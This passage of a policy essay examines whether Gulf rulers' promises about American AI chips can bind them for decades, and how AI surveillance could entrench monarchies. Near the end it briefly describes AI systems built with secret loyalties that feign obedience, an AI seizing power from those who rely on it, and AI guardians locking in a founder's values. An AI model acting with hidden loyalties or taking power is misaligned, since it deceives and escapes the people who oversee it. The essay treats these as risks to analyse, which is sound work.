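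A later administration could also restore the old conditions, and the November rule shows how quickly BIS can tighten its terms. But the change would mainly affect chips that had not yet been shipped.

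## Whether an absolute ruler's promise can last for decades

If a later American administration added a limit on how Gulf governments may use their chips, and the rulers accepted it, their promise would have to last through about five American presidential elections and several generations of hardware to matter in the 2040s. Scholars have long studied promises like this, mainly those made by kings who borrowed money and by governments that invited foreign companies to drill for oil.

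### Why a strong ruler's word is weak

An absolute ruler can break a promise without anyone's permission. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines this problem in English history. The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and dismissed judges who opposed them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, and the king later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Lenders trusted the government more because it was less free to break its word. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

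North and Weingast concluded that the new institutions let the government make a credible commitment, meaning a promise others can rely on because the government either can't break it or would lose too much by doing so. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have no such institutions, so even a ruler who sincerely wanted to bind himself would have trouble doing it.

Stasavage (2002) qualified this account in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, arguing that giving more people the power to block a decision can make a government's promises more believable, but only if some of those people want the promise kept. The other six Emirati rulers have some say in federal decisions but little reason now to defend OpenAI's contract. If the UAE does spread its data centers across the country, a few of them may gain a reason to do so, though Abu Dhabi would still have most of the power.

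Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described a related problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company opens a mine, it can demand good terms, because the host government wants its money and skills and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is working, the company cannot move it, the risk of failure has passed, and local staff have learned to run it. The government then raises taxes, asks for a share and may finally take over the mine.

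Data centers only partly fit the theory. The land, power lines and trained staff stay useful for decades and strengthen the host's position, as a mine would. But most of the money goes into chips that soon need replacing. When Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturers in developing countries in 1987, he did not find the inevitable decline in the companies' position seen in oil and mining. Over decades, whether a Gulf ruler keeps his promise to an American company depends more on whether he still needs its future products than on what it has already built.

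### Reputation and foreign arbitration

Rulers without parliaments have often kept their promises, or at least returned to them. Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers four times between 1557 and 1596, and no court could force him to pay. The bankers kept lending because he settled with them each time and would need them again.

A little algebra shows when such a relationship holds. Let *G* be what the ruler gains at once by breaking a promise and *v* what the relationship is worth to him each year. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he puts on next year compared with this one. If breaking the promise would end the relationship for good, he does better to keep it as long as

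G < δv ÷ (1 − δ).

A secure ruler with a *δ* of 0.9 counts the future as worth nine years of the relationship, while one who fears for his throne and has a *δ* of 0.5 counts it as worth one. *δ*, *v* and *G* can all change over a few decades. Good Chinese chips would lower *v*, a war or a close race between states would raise *G*, and unrest at home would lower *δ*. A promise that is safe in 2026 may therefore no longer hold in 2040, even under the same ruler.

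Arbitration abroad takes a dispute out of the ruler's own courts, and a company has used it successfully against Saudi Arabia. In 1954, the kingdom gave the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis a preferential right to transport Saudi oil. Aramco, then an American-owned company, objected that its concession already covered transport, and in 1958 a tribunal in Geneva ruled in its favor. The government accepted the ruling, but the defeat made it less willing to agree to arbitration again. In 1963, it barred its agencies from doing so without special permission.

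Both Gulf states have since joined the New York Convention, under which courts in other countries enforce arbitration awards. A company that won a case could try to collect from the state's commercial property abroad, and the Gulf funds own a great deal of it. But tribunals usually award money. If the Emirati state seized a data center and paid a fair price for it, the investors would have little left to complain about, and the state would still have the machines. Arbitration therefore does much less for people who worry about what a ruler might do with a data center than it does for the owner.

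### The takeover of Aramco

The Saudi takeover of Aramco followed Vernon's pattern closely. The 1933 concession was to run for 60 years. In 1950, the government obtained half the profits through a new tax. By the early 1970s it wanted ownership as well, and in late 1972 the four American companies that owned Aramco agreed to sell the government 25% of the business, rising to 51% by 1982.

That timetable lasted less than two years. Oil prices quadrupled, other producers were nationalizing their fields, and in 1974 the Saudi state took 60%. In 1980 the state agreed to buy the rest, with financial effect from 1976, and in 1988 a royal decree created the present Saudi company. The state paid the American owners, who went on buying Saudi oil and supplying engineers. It used no soldiers, and the owners had good reason not to resist, because access to the oil was worth more to them than the shares.

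The companies came out of this fairly well, but the episode is less reassuring about whether they had control. During the embargo of October 1973, King Faisal ordered Aramco to stop supplying the United States, including its armed forces. The state then owned only 25% of the company, but its American managers carried out the order because they expected to lose everything if they refused. An American operator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh might face the same choice in a crisis, and legal ownership would not help it much.

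The original promise of American ownership lasted 40 years, which is a long time for any contract. It failed when the business became much more valuable and the Saudis were increasingly able to run it themselves. Both of these changes could also happen with AI.

### Iran after 1979

Iran is a harder case for those who rely on American supply. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the shah's government in 1957, under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, and supplied a research reactor that started up in Tehran in 1967. It also sold the shah 80 F-14 fighters, then among the best in the world, and delivered 79. The shah was a close partner who depended on Washington for his weapons. After the 1979 revolution, the reactor and the fighters belonged to a government that held American diplomats hostage.

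Washington cut off fuel and spare parts. Iran kept many of the F-14s flying through its 1980–1988 war with Iraq by stripping some to repair others, smuggling parts and making its own. A few could still fly more than forty years after the revolution. The reactor received new fuel from Argentina in the 1990s. When that ran low, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% in 2010, saying the reactor needed the fuel. The embargo weakened Iran for decades, but it also gave Iran a reason to learn to do without its supplier.

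According to The Week's *A new arms race?* (2026), Atoms for Peace inadvertently laid the groundwork for Iran's nuclear ambitions. That is fair if it refers to the reactor and the scientists American universities trained. It would be an exaggeration to say that the United States supplied the means to make a bomb, because Iran got its centrifuge designs through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

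Concern for reputation did not protect the shah's promises, because the new government wanted to be known for rejecting them. Iran's assets abroad gave American claimants more protection. President Carter froze about $12 billion of them, and the 1981 settlement set aside some of that money to pay awards from a new claims tribunal in The Hague. American companies and citizens eventually received more than $2.5 billion. Even a revolutionary government paid when its opponent already held its money, which suggests that Emirati investments in the United States could be a real restraint on the UAE. But the claimants again recovered only money, and Iran kept the reactor and the aircraft.

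### The Emirati ban on enrichment and the Saudi exception

In 2009, the UAE promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, or reprocess used fuel, which extracts plutonium. The two governments signed the final agreement on May 21, and it took effect on December 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* explained that the United States can cancel the agreement if the UAE breaks its promise. In exceptional circumstances, the United States can also require the UAE to send sensitive nuclear material out of the country.

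The ban on enrichment has held for almost 17 years, during which the UAE built the Arab world's only nuclear power plant. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in July that the country still did not enrich uranium. This is the best evidence that a Gulf monarchy can keep a promise for a long time, but it was not a hard promise to keep. The UAE can buy fuel more cheaply than it could make it, and international inspectors can look for enrichment. A ruler has stronger reasons to use AI against his critics than to enrich uranium, and no inspectors check whether he does.

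The United States also assured the UAE that no other country in the Middle East without nuclear weapons would get better terms. If one does, the UAE can ask to reopen its agreement, but it does not automatically gain the right to enrich uranium.

That clause will soon matter. American and Saudi ministers signed a nuclear agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on August 24. Writing on December 3 in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), Nour Eid expects the agreement to take effect later that month.

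| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Possible after a two-year joint study |
| Limit on enrichment | No enrichment allowed | 5%, or up to 20% after a second study |
| Extra inspections | The stricter international standard, the Additional Protocol | A separate arrangement for sites covered by the agreement |
| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

The study would end around December 2028, a few weeks before the next American president takes office. Trump has added to the uncertainty. *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) reports that he has denied that the deal permits enrichment and has said that it depends on Saudi recognition of Israel. The deal's text contains no such condition.

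Experts disagree about how well the agreement would restrain Riyadh. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, finds that the agreement gives Washington something close to a veto over Saudi projects and forbids the transfer of secret enrichment data. The Arms Control Association (2026) objects that inspectors would probably have no right to visit undeclared sites. It also cites a press report that Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study goes against an American-built plant. Both can be right, because Nephew mainly describes projects the two countries would run together, but the association's concern matters more over 30 years.

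A Saudi enrichment plant would most likely be a "black box" that Americans build and run without letting Saudis see the machines. Stargate UAE rests on a similar idea. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize or nationalize the enrichment plant if relations broke down, and asks Congress to find out how the administration would respond. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology in this way to a country without nuclear weapons, so there is no record of how well the idea works.

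As with the chips, the supplier loosened its terms before the recipient broke any. Leber and Menton write that the value of the Emirati "gold standard" is "rapidly depreciating". They say the negotiations took so long partly because Saudi Arabia insisted on a better deal than the UAE's. The UAE can now ask for the same uranium terms as Saudi Arabia, which has good reason to seek the UAE's terms on chips.

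### Cutting off new chips and repairs

Some restraints would work even if the ruler's promise were worthless. The simplest is to stop delivering chips and servers. Operators replace this equipment every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A Gulf state that wanted to stay near the frontier for 20 years would therefore have to buy between three and seven complete sets, and the supplier could refuse each time.

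Suppose a state has 2% of the world's compute when deliveries end, and the world total goes on growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if none of its chips break, its share after three years will be

2% ÷ 2.5³ = 2% ÷ 15.6 ≈ 0.13%.

The same chips will also do more work over time, because models are becoming cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Part of that decline comes from better chips and lower prices, which would not help a state that could no longer buy anything. The table therefore assumes that each year, better models and software alone triple the work a chip can do at the same quality.

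| Years without deliveries | Share of world compute | Work of the same quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 2 | 0.32% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 27 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 243 |

Breakdowns would reduce both figures. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, 73% would be left after three years. The state would then have about 0.09% of the world's compute and would do 20 times as much work as it did originally.

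The falling share matters most in rivalry between states. An army that plans with AI needs to plan better than its opponent, and a laboratory that wants to lead has to outspend other laboratories. Their rivals also get the cheaper models, and have far more chips to run them on. A state cut off for three years would no longer be able to compete in any such race, although it could still use its old machines against a neighbor that had even less.

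For control at home, the amount of AI work a ruler can do matters more than his share of the world's computing power. The number of residents whose messages a government might read does not grow 2.5-fold a year. By the earlier estimate, 72 chips could read and summarize the daily messages of everyone in the UAE. If efficiency tripled every year, about three chips could do the same work at the same quality after three years. Dissidents would also have better tools, including better encryption, so the police would not necessarily prevail. But an embargo that left a ruler unable to compete internationally would hardly hinder his security service.

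This restraint will also weaken if growth in world compute slows. At 2.5-fold a year, world compute would increase about 90-million-fold in 20 years, which is very unlikely given the limits on electricity and chip factories. If growth fell to 33% a year, a country that had 2% of world compute and could add no more would still have 0.84% after three years, and its share would take about a decade to fall to 0.11%. By the 2040s, a ruler may be able to wait out an embargo that would have ruined him in 2026.

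He might also have found a Chinese supplier by then, or Washington might choose not to refuse. An administration that wanted oil, bases or investment could renew deliveries after an abuse, and US policy could change after any of the five elections.

### Locks inside the chips

A lock in the hardware could restrain a ruler who already has the chips. In the strictest version, a protected circuit in each chip counts hours or calculations. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new license, which only the manufacturer or a regulator can issue, using a secret key. The license can arrive as a short code, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. If the host state seized the building, the chips would become useless once their licenses ran out, without anyone having to send a signal.

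Engineers have built some of the parts. Nvidia's recent data center chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and running approved software, a feature meant for customers with secret data. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software to help operators check where their chips were. The company opposes anything stricter. After Chinese officials questioned it about hidden controls, it wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

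American lawmakers have concentrated on tracking the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, to catch smugglers who send them to China. This would not help against a host government, because chips that the Emirati state seized in Abu Dhabi would still be at their licensed location. Washington's published terms for the Gulf do not require chips that stop working without a renewed license.

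The first chips in Abu Dhabi will therefore probably arrive without a strict lock, and adding one to a finished chip is very hard. Later chips could have one, but a state with physical access and years to work could look for flaws in the circuit or bribe someone for the key. Buyers might also prefer an unlocked Chinese chip. At least one of these would probably happen within 20 years.

A lock that holds for five years rather than 20 is still useful, however, because the chips will matter much less in a contest between states by the time someone breaks it, and the next generation of chips can have a new lock. But a few old, unlocked chips are still enough for surveillance. A lock also cannot detect whether a legitimate customer is summarizing medical records or police files, unless it reports so much about the work that few customers would accept it.

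This gives whoever issues the licenses great power. The more freely Washington used the lock in unrelated disputes, such as one over oil, the faster other countries would look for chips without a lock.

### American military protection

The Gulf rulers also depend on the United States for defense. The US normally keeps about 40,000 troops at nearly 20 sites from Jordan to Oman, according to The New Indian Express' *Pentagon weighs reducing Gulf troop presence* (2026). A ruler who seized an American data center would risk losing interceptors, intelligence and spare parts for his aircraft. That risk may restrain him more than any contract while Iran is firing missiles across the Gulf.

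Both sides have begun to doubt the arrangement. The Pentagon was considering a smaller presence in August and was still weighing changes a month later, according to The National's *Pentagon weighs changes to US 'force posture' in Middle East and Europe* (2026). On August 7, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and nuclear-armed Pakistan signed the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement, which commits them to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

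Cook (2026), in *The U.S.-Led Middle East Order Is Over. The Mecca Agreement Proves It*, sees the pact as the end of five decades of American leadership in the region. He traces Saudi doubts to events such as Trump's unwillingness to directly defend the kingdom after Iran attacked its oil facilities in 2019. American policy has also changed sharply from one president to the next.

Cook's title overstates his evidence. Two days after the signing, the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, fired on a refinery in the Saudi city of Jazan, and Riyadh did not call on its new partners. Arab Center Washington DC's *Diversification Without Substitution* expects no real military response under the pact, which creates no joint command or standing forces. *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the pact as a complement to the American role. For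 now, neither Gulf state has another protector as strong as the United States. The UAE, which is outside the pact and a rival of Saudi Arabia, has even fewer alternatives in the region.

The Gulf monarchies' dependence on American protection still gives Washington less influence over data centers than it seems to. The United States wants its Gulf bases for its own reasons, so a threat to leave because a ministry was spying on residents would not be believable. A threat to leave after the seizure of a data center or a transfer of secrets to China would be more believable. At present, Washington is granting favors to the monarchies. Leber and Menton describe the nuclear deal and the sale of sensitive technology to the UAE as concessions that help keep the monarchies on Washington's side during the war.

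Over 20 years, the protection could end because American voters tire of it or because the threat from Iran disappears. It could also continue but no longer give the United States leverage, if the United States came to need the campuses and the bases so much that it would defend the ruler whatever he did. The ruler could also be overthrown, as the shah of Iran was, and the shah's dependence on American weapons did not bind the people who overthrew him.

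### No contract alone, or no arrangement at all

A contract alone cannot bind an absolute ruler for decades. His own courts won't enforce it against him, and foreign courts can usually award only money. The Saudi timetable of 1972 shows how quickly even a negotiated deal can fail when the stakes rise. The Emirati ban on uranium enrichment has held up much better, but the UAE has not yet had a strong wish to enrich.

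Some arrangements could bind an absolute ruler without depending on his honesty. The United States could deliver chips in small batches, require licenses that expire, and keep enough Emirati and Saudi investments within reach of its courts to make seizing a campus expensive. Together, these measures could probably keep a seized campus from changing the balance of power between states for the next ten years. It is doubtful that they could do so for 20 years, because American chips would have to stay well ahead and American governments would have to stay willing to withhold them.

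The second requirement also poses a commitment problem, this time for Washington. American nuclear law offers a partial model. It requires permanent international safeguards on exported material and a US right to demand its exports back after certain violations. It also gives Congress 90 days in session to review each agreement. No comparable law covers chips for the UAE. Putting a few conditions into statute would make them harder to drop quietly.

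It could be dropped. Since 2020, American law has discouraged nuclear agreements with countries that refuse the stricter inspections, but a president can go ahead if he sends Congress a report explaining why. Trump sent one for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, and probably override a veto, to block the agreement. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on November 3, but AGSI expects the agreement to take effect before the new Congress meets in January.

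Even a strict American statute would do little to limit how the rulers use AI on their own subjects. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and test dust for traces of enrichment, but a surveillance program might run on a few ordinary-looking servers inside a ministry. To verify a condition on domestic use, inspectors would need access to police files as well as machines, and a ruler would have to keep admitting them long after he had stopped needing new chips for that use. The precedents give little reason to expect that he would.

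## Whether advanced AI would make absolute monarchies harder to replace

If no contract or treaty can reliably bind a Gulf ruler for decades, another possible safeguard is that rulers are eventually replaced. A ruler who misuses his power may lose it, and his heir may agree to share it. This safeguard would be weaker if AI helped absolute monarchs keep their thrones.

### How autocrats lose power

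Insiders removed more than two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or regular procedures such as elections, according to *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012). Svolik counts generals, ministers and others in the dictator's inner circle as insiders.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
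| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik also left out hereditary successions, so the figures do not cover the usual way a king leaves office. The pattern has changed somewhat since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups now account for a smaller share of exits and popular revolts for a larger one, partly because there are far fewer military governments.

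A regime often outlives its ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In monarchies, rivals or opponents ousted about 5% of rulers a year, but only about 2% of the regimes ended. The figure for military regimes was about 13%. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy's chance of lasting 20 years would be

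0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%,

against about 6% for a military regime. A monarchy's chance of lasting until 2070, when Mohammed bin Salman could still be on the throne, would be about 41%.

Geddes and her colleagues found that the end of a monarchy led to democracy in only one of eight countries, Nepal, and that democracy was unstable. Qaddafi took power in Libya and Khomeini in Iran, while Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan went through long civil wars. Eight countries are too few for a firm prediction, but they suggest that whoever overthrew a Gulf ruler might be just as unaccountable. The new rulers would also take control of the country's AI chips.

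### Why the Gulf monarchies have lasted

At the average rate of 2% a year, about four of the six Gulf monarchies would have ended since 1971, but all six still exist. Three of them needed foreign troops. British and Iranian forces helped Oman's sultan defeat a long rebellion in the country's south, which ended around 1976. Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition restored the emir seven months later. In Bahrain, well over 100,000 people marched against the government in February 2011, in a country with fewer than 570,000 citizens. Saudi Arabia and its neighbors sent about 1,500 soldiers and police, and the king then crushed the protests.

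*All in the Family* (1999), by the political scientist Michael Herb, argues that monarchies are stable when the ruler shares power with his relatives, who hold the most important offices of state. To overthrow such a monarchy, an outsider has to defeat the whole family, because its members command the police and the army. The relatives also bargain over the succession and can depose a ruler who fails. Senior Saudi princes replaced King Saud with his brother Faisal in 1964. When a nephew murdered Faisal in 1975, another brother took over the same day. The kings of Libya and Afghanistan kept their relatives out of key posts, and both lost their thrones.

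The other common explanation is oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxes. Such a government can pay for schools, salaries and police without asking its citizens for money, so they have less to bargain with. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that growing oil income had made them more authoritarian.

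Herb thinks the rentier theory exaggerates what money can do. Gulf citizens regard the oil as theirs, so they don't feel they owe loyalty in return for a share of it, and distributing it unevenly makes enemies. Iran, Iraq and Libya all had oil when their kings fell. But Allen McDuffee, who reviewed the book, points out that Oman fits Herb's account badly, because its sultan did not fill the state with relatives, yet the country was stable after the rebellion.

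Yom and Gause (2012), in *Resilient Royals*, give less weight to monarchy itself. They argue that the surviving kings built alliances with groups such as merchants, clerics and tribes, maintained those alliances with oil money or aid, and had help from foreign protectors when that was not enough. During the Arab Spring, the Saudi government promised $130 billion for jobs, salaries and development, and Kuwait gave every citizen $3,500. Yom and Gause suggest that even Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, might have stayed in power if he had suddenly found $100 billion in oil.

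Each of these supports could weaken. In *How Monarchies End*, Grand (2023) expects the Gulf states to earn less from oil as the world's energy supply changes, and to get less protection from the United States. He also thinks Arab citizens have become less willing to give their rulers unconditional loyalty. In *Monarchism matters*, Herb (2012) writes that in 2011 the kings benefited from comparison with the region's hated presidents and could still make believable promises of reform. Neither advantage is permanent. Still, two years after Grand's article, Yom (2025) counted eight ruling Arab monarchies in *Arab Monarchism in Comparative-Historical Perspective*.

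AI can add only a little to the security of rulers who are already secure. It may have a larger effect by replacing their current sources of support as these weaken.

### Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A ruler who orders his troops to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. In Romania in 1989, the army stopped shooting at protesters, and soldiers arrested the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, within three days. The Iranian monarchy collapsed in February 1979 on the day its army declared itself neutral.

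Someone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed many people's cooperation, and any of them might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, because AI systems could do much of these people's work and be loyal to a single leader. The paper is mostly about how a small group could take power, including in a democracy. A Gulf monarch already has power, but he needs the same kinds of people to keep it.

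AI would probably replace desk workers before soldiers. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people. At the same ratio, the UAE would need about 60,000 officers to watch its 11 million residents, equal to about 5% of Emirati citizens. No ruler could recruit that many without taking on people who might warn a friend, sell a file or do the job badly. By the earlier estimate, one rack of chips could read and summarize every resident's messages. AI would therefore remove a limit on surveillance that matters more in a small country than in China.

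Gulf rulers already rely less on their own citizens for physical force than most governments do. Bahrain has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, and the UAE has hired Colombian soldiers. These recruits have few local ties and may be more willing to fire on a crowd. But they can go home if the fighting gets too dangerous, and Saudi Arabia will send troops to help Bahrain's king only as long as its government wants him to survive. Armed drones and robots could free a ruler from both risks. For now, he still needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and repair the drones, so he has to worry about whether they will obey.

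### Income without workers

Some writers compare AI to oil. If machines did most of the work, a government could fund itself with income from chips and electricity, much as an oil state does with income from oil. It would have less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, and workers could no longer win concessions by striking.

Kings have lost a great deal of power because of strikes. In 1920, Christian X of Denmark dismissed a prime minister who would not annex part of Schleswig against the wishes of its voters. Crowds protested, and the trade unions threatened a general strike. The king gave way, and Grand notes that the Danish monarchy has not interfered in parliamentary politics since. Even an oil state can be vulnerable to strikes. In late 1978, striking oil workers halted most of Iran's exports and helped bring down the shah.

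Workers in the Gulf have much less of this power to lose. Most residents of the UAE are foreigners, and the government can deport them if they strike. Many citizens work for the state, which creates some of these jobs to keep them content, and a ruler would gain little by automating those. Citizens can still frighten a ruler into spending more on them, as they did in 2011. If AI made revolt much easier to prevent, he could pay them less, so the danger to their living standards comes mainly from surveillance and automated force.

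AI income could matter more later. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both introduced a value-added tax in 2018. The Saudi government tripled its rate to 15% in 2020, and the UAE began taxing corporate profits in 2023. If oil income falls, further taxes could follow, along with demands for a say in how the government spends the money. A large income from AI would let the rulers avoid both the taxes and the demands.

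The planned data centers are too small to bring in as much money as oil. At the Carnegie paper's revenue figure for new sites, Humain's 3 GW would bring in at most $72 billion a year, compared with the roughly $200 billion the Saudi state earned from oil in 2024. Humain would also have to pay for the buildings and keep replacing the chips, and it would earn only rent on the sites it leased out. The rulers would do better if AI greatly increased the value of everything their investment funds own, including shares in American technology companies, but those gains would not depend on having data centers in the Gulf.

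### Rivals inside the ruling family

Since most autocrats who lose power lose it to insiders, a ruler may value AI most for watching his own relatives and generals. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can effectively stop him from taking their share of power only by threatening to replace him. Svolik calls a system where they can still do so a contested autocracy. If the ruler wins enough of these struggles, he becomes an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer threaten. Such rulers usually leave office through natural death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion.

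People plotting to replace a monarch need to find allies before the ruler discovers them. An AI system that tracked the calls, payments and travel of a few thousand princes and officers would make this much harder, and it would need very little computing power. The princes would have no similar way to monitor the ruler's plans.

Mohammed bin Salman went a long way toward established autocracy without advanced AI. In June 2017, King Salman made him crown prince in place of an older cousin, Mohammed bin Nayef. That November, the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The family still holds many offices, but it can no longer bargain with the crown prince as it did with earlier kings. AI could help him prevent the family from regaining that bargaining power.

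By Herb's reasoning, AI that protects a ruler from his own family might weaken the monarchy even as it makes him safer. The princes who deposed Saud in 1964 probably helped the monarchy, because he had brought the state close to bankruptcy. If AI had protected him, he might have kept governing badly until people outside the family overthrew them all. A monarchy that cannot replace a bad king depends heavily on his health and judgment, and on the AI systems that protect him.

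AI would also give power to whoever runs it. A king cannot check for himself whether an AI system's output is accurate and complete, so the official in charge of the system could hide a plot or invent one. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoon is both national security adviser and chairman of G42. His brother, the president, made his own son crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2023, passing over Sheikh Tahnoon and several other brothers. No public evidence suggests that Sheikh Tahnoon wants the throne, but an ambitious man in his position would have access to many of the tools meant to protect the ruler. A careful king might split the work between rival agencies, as autocrats often do with their armies, and lose some of AI's efficiency.

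Foreign developers are a further risk for him. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, so that it appears to obey its user while serving somebody else. A Gulf ruler who puts an American or Chinese model in charge of his security has to trust that nobody has done this. A reader commenting on the online version of the paper argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they cannot easily use humans to control it, and that they might make it easy for the AI to take power for itself. A king who had dismissed his disloyal officers would be in the same position.

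### A ruler's aims after his death

Death has always limited what an autocrat can impose. General Franco, Spain's dictator, chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the principles of the regime. Franco died in 1975, and less than two years later Spain held free elections with the new king's support. In 2008, the king of Bhutan gave up his supremacy in favor of a parliament without a revolution. A Saudi or Emirati heir might do the same, perhaps because he found absolute rule exhausting or thought it would end badly.

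Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could make a founder's wishes last much longer. They assume AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has three steps:

1. An AI system could preserve a detailed account of someone's values and apply it to new situations. Digital copies need not degrade, and an institution could store them in many places.
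2. AI workers could carry out those values without the private ambitions that lead human officials astray. If some of them changed over time, the institution could restart an original copy and ask it to judge.
3. If the institution also had unrivaled military and economic power, it could defend itself against everyone else, perhaps for millions of years.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how rulers could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it the power to do so, and use the original version to check its successors. Franco could have left such an AI in place to stop Juan Carlos from holding elections.

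Finnveden and colleagues say that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen set of values. For the third step, they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. Two states with perhaps 1–3% of the world's compute could not protect a guardian from the United States or China. A guardian might last a few reigns if the great powers did not care what happened inside the country.

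The heir would be a more immediate obstacle. An AI guardian could control him only if the old king had already given it command of the treasury, the police and the army, and few kings would give up that much while alive. If the king waited, the heir would have strong reason to switch the system off after the funeral. Islamic law has long let the founder of an endowment set conditions meant to last forever, and judges enforced such conditions for centuries. But in 1952, a few weeks after overthrowing the monarchy, Egypt's new government abolished the endowments that supported founders' families. An AI guardian would also need electricity, spare parts and new chips, so anyone who controlled these could shut it down.

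More modest uses of AI could still make change less likely. A new king who inherited a system that reported every sign of opposition would face less pressure to reform than his father had. He could still choose to reform, but Grand notes that the Danish and Swedish kings of the 19th and early 20th centuries accepted reforms their opponents had demanded rather than initiating them.

### Very little direct evidence

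In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems, an older form of AI. Officials bought more of these systems after local unrest, and places that had bought more saw fewer protests afterward, even in weather that normally brings people onto the streets. The study is good evidence that AI can suppress protest, but it does not show that AI keeps a government in power, since the Chinese government was in no danger of falling.

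In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that autocracies that survived between 2000 and 2017 had used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. But a rich and well-organized government can afford better surveillance and is also more likely to survive for other reasons.

There is very little evidence on how the far more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 affect regime survival, and there will probably be little for a long time. If each of the eight Arab monarchies had a 2% chance of falling each year, one would fall about every six years. If AI halved that risk, one would fall about every twelve. Researchers would need many decades to tell the two rates apart, and by then the answer would be of little use to anyone deciding where to build data centers. The case that AI will entrench these rulers therefore rests mainly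 on reasoning about why past rulers fell.

### Which of these uses need data centers at home

Some uses of AI that would help a ruler stay in power need much more computing than others, and he could do some of that computing abroad.

| Use | Computing needed | Need for data centers at home |
|---|---|---|
| Watching relatives and officers | Part of one rack | A server room is enough |
| Reading residents' messages | About one rack | A server room is enough |
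| Doing the work of 100,000 officials | 11 MW, or 110–570 MW with the best models | Useful protection against a cutoff |
| Replacing oil income | Many gigawatts, or shares in AI companies | None if the income comes from shares abroad |
| Keeping a founder's aims in force | Unknown | Probably essential |

The third row uses the earlier estimates for agents on long tasks. It counts only working hours, so it does not mean that AI could do everything the officials do.

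A security service that rented computing power abroad could lose it whenever the operator or its government objected. A cutoff during an uprising could be disastrous for a ruler who had already dismissed the people the AI replaced. Foreign operators could therefore restrain him, but only until he moved the work to open-weight models on his own machines.

A Gulf ruler does not need a gigawatt data center for the surveillance that could do most to protect him from his relatives and subjects. A data center that size would matter much more if he wanted the best AI models to do a large part of the state's work. He would also need the models' weights, because otherwise an American company could still stop that work.
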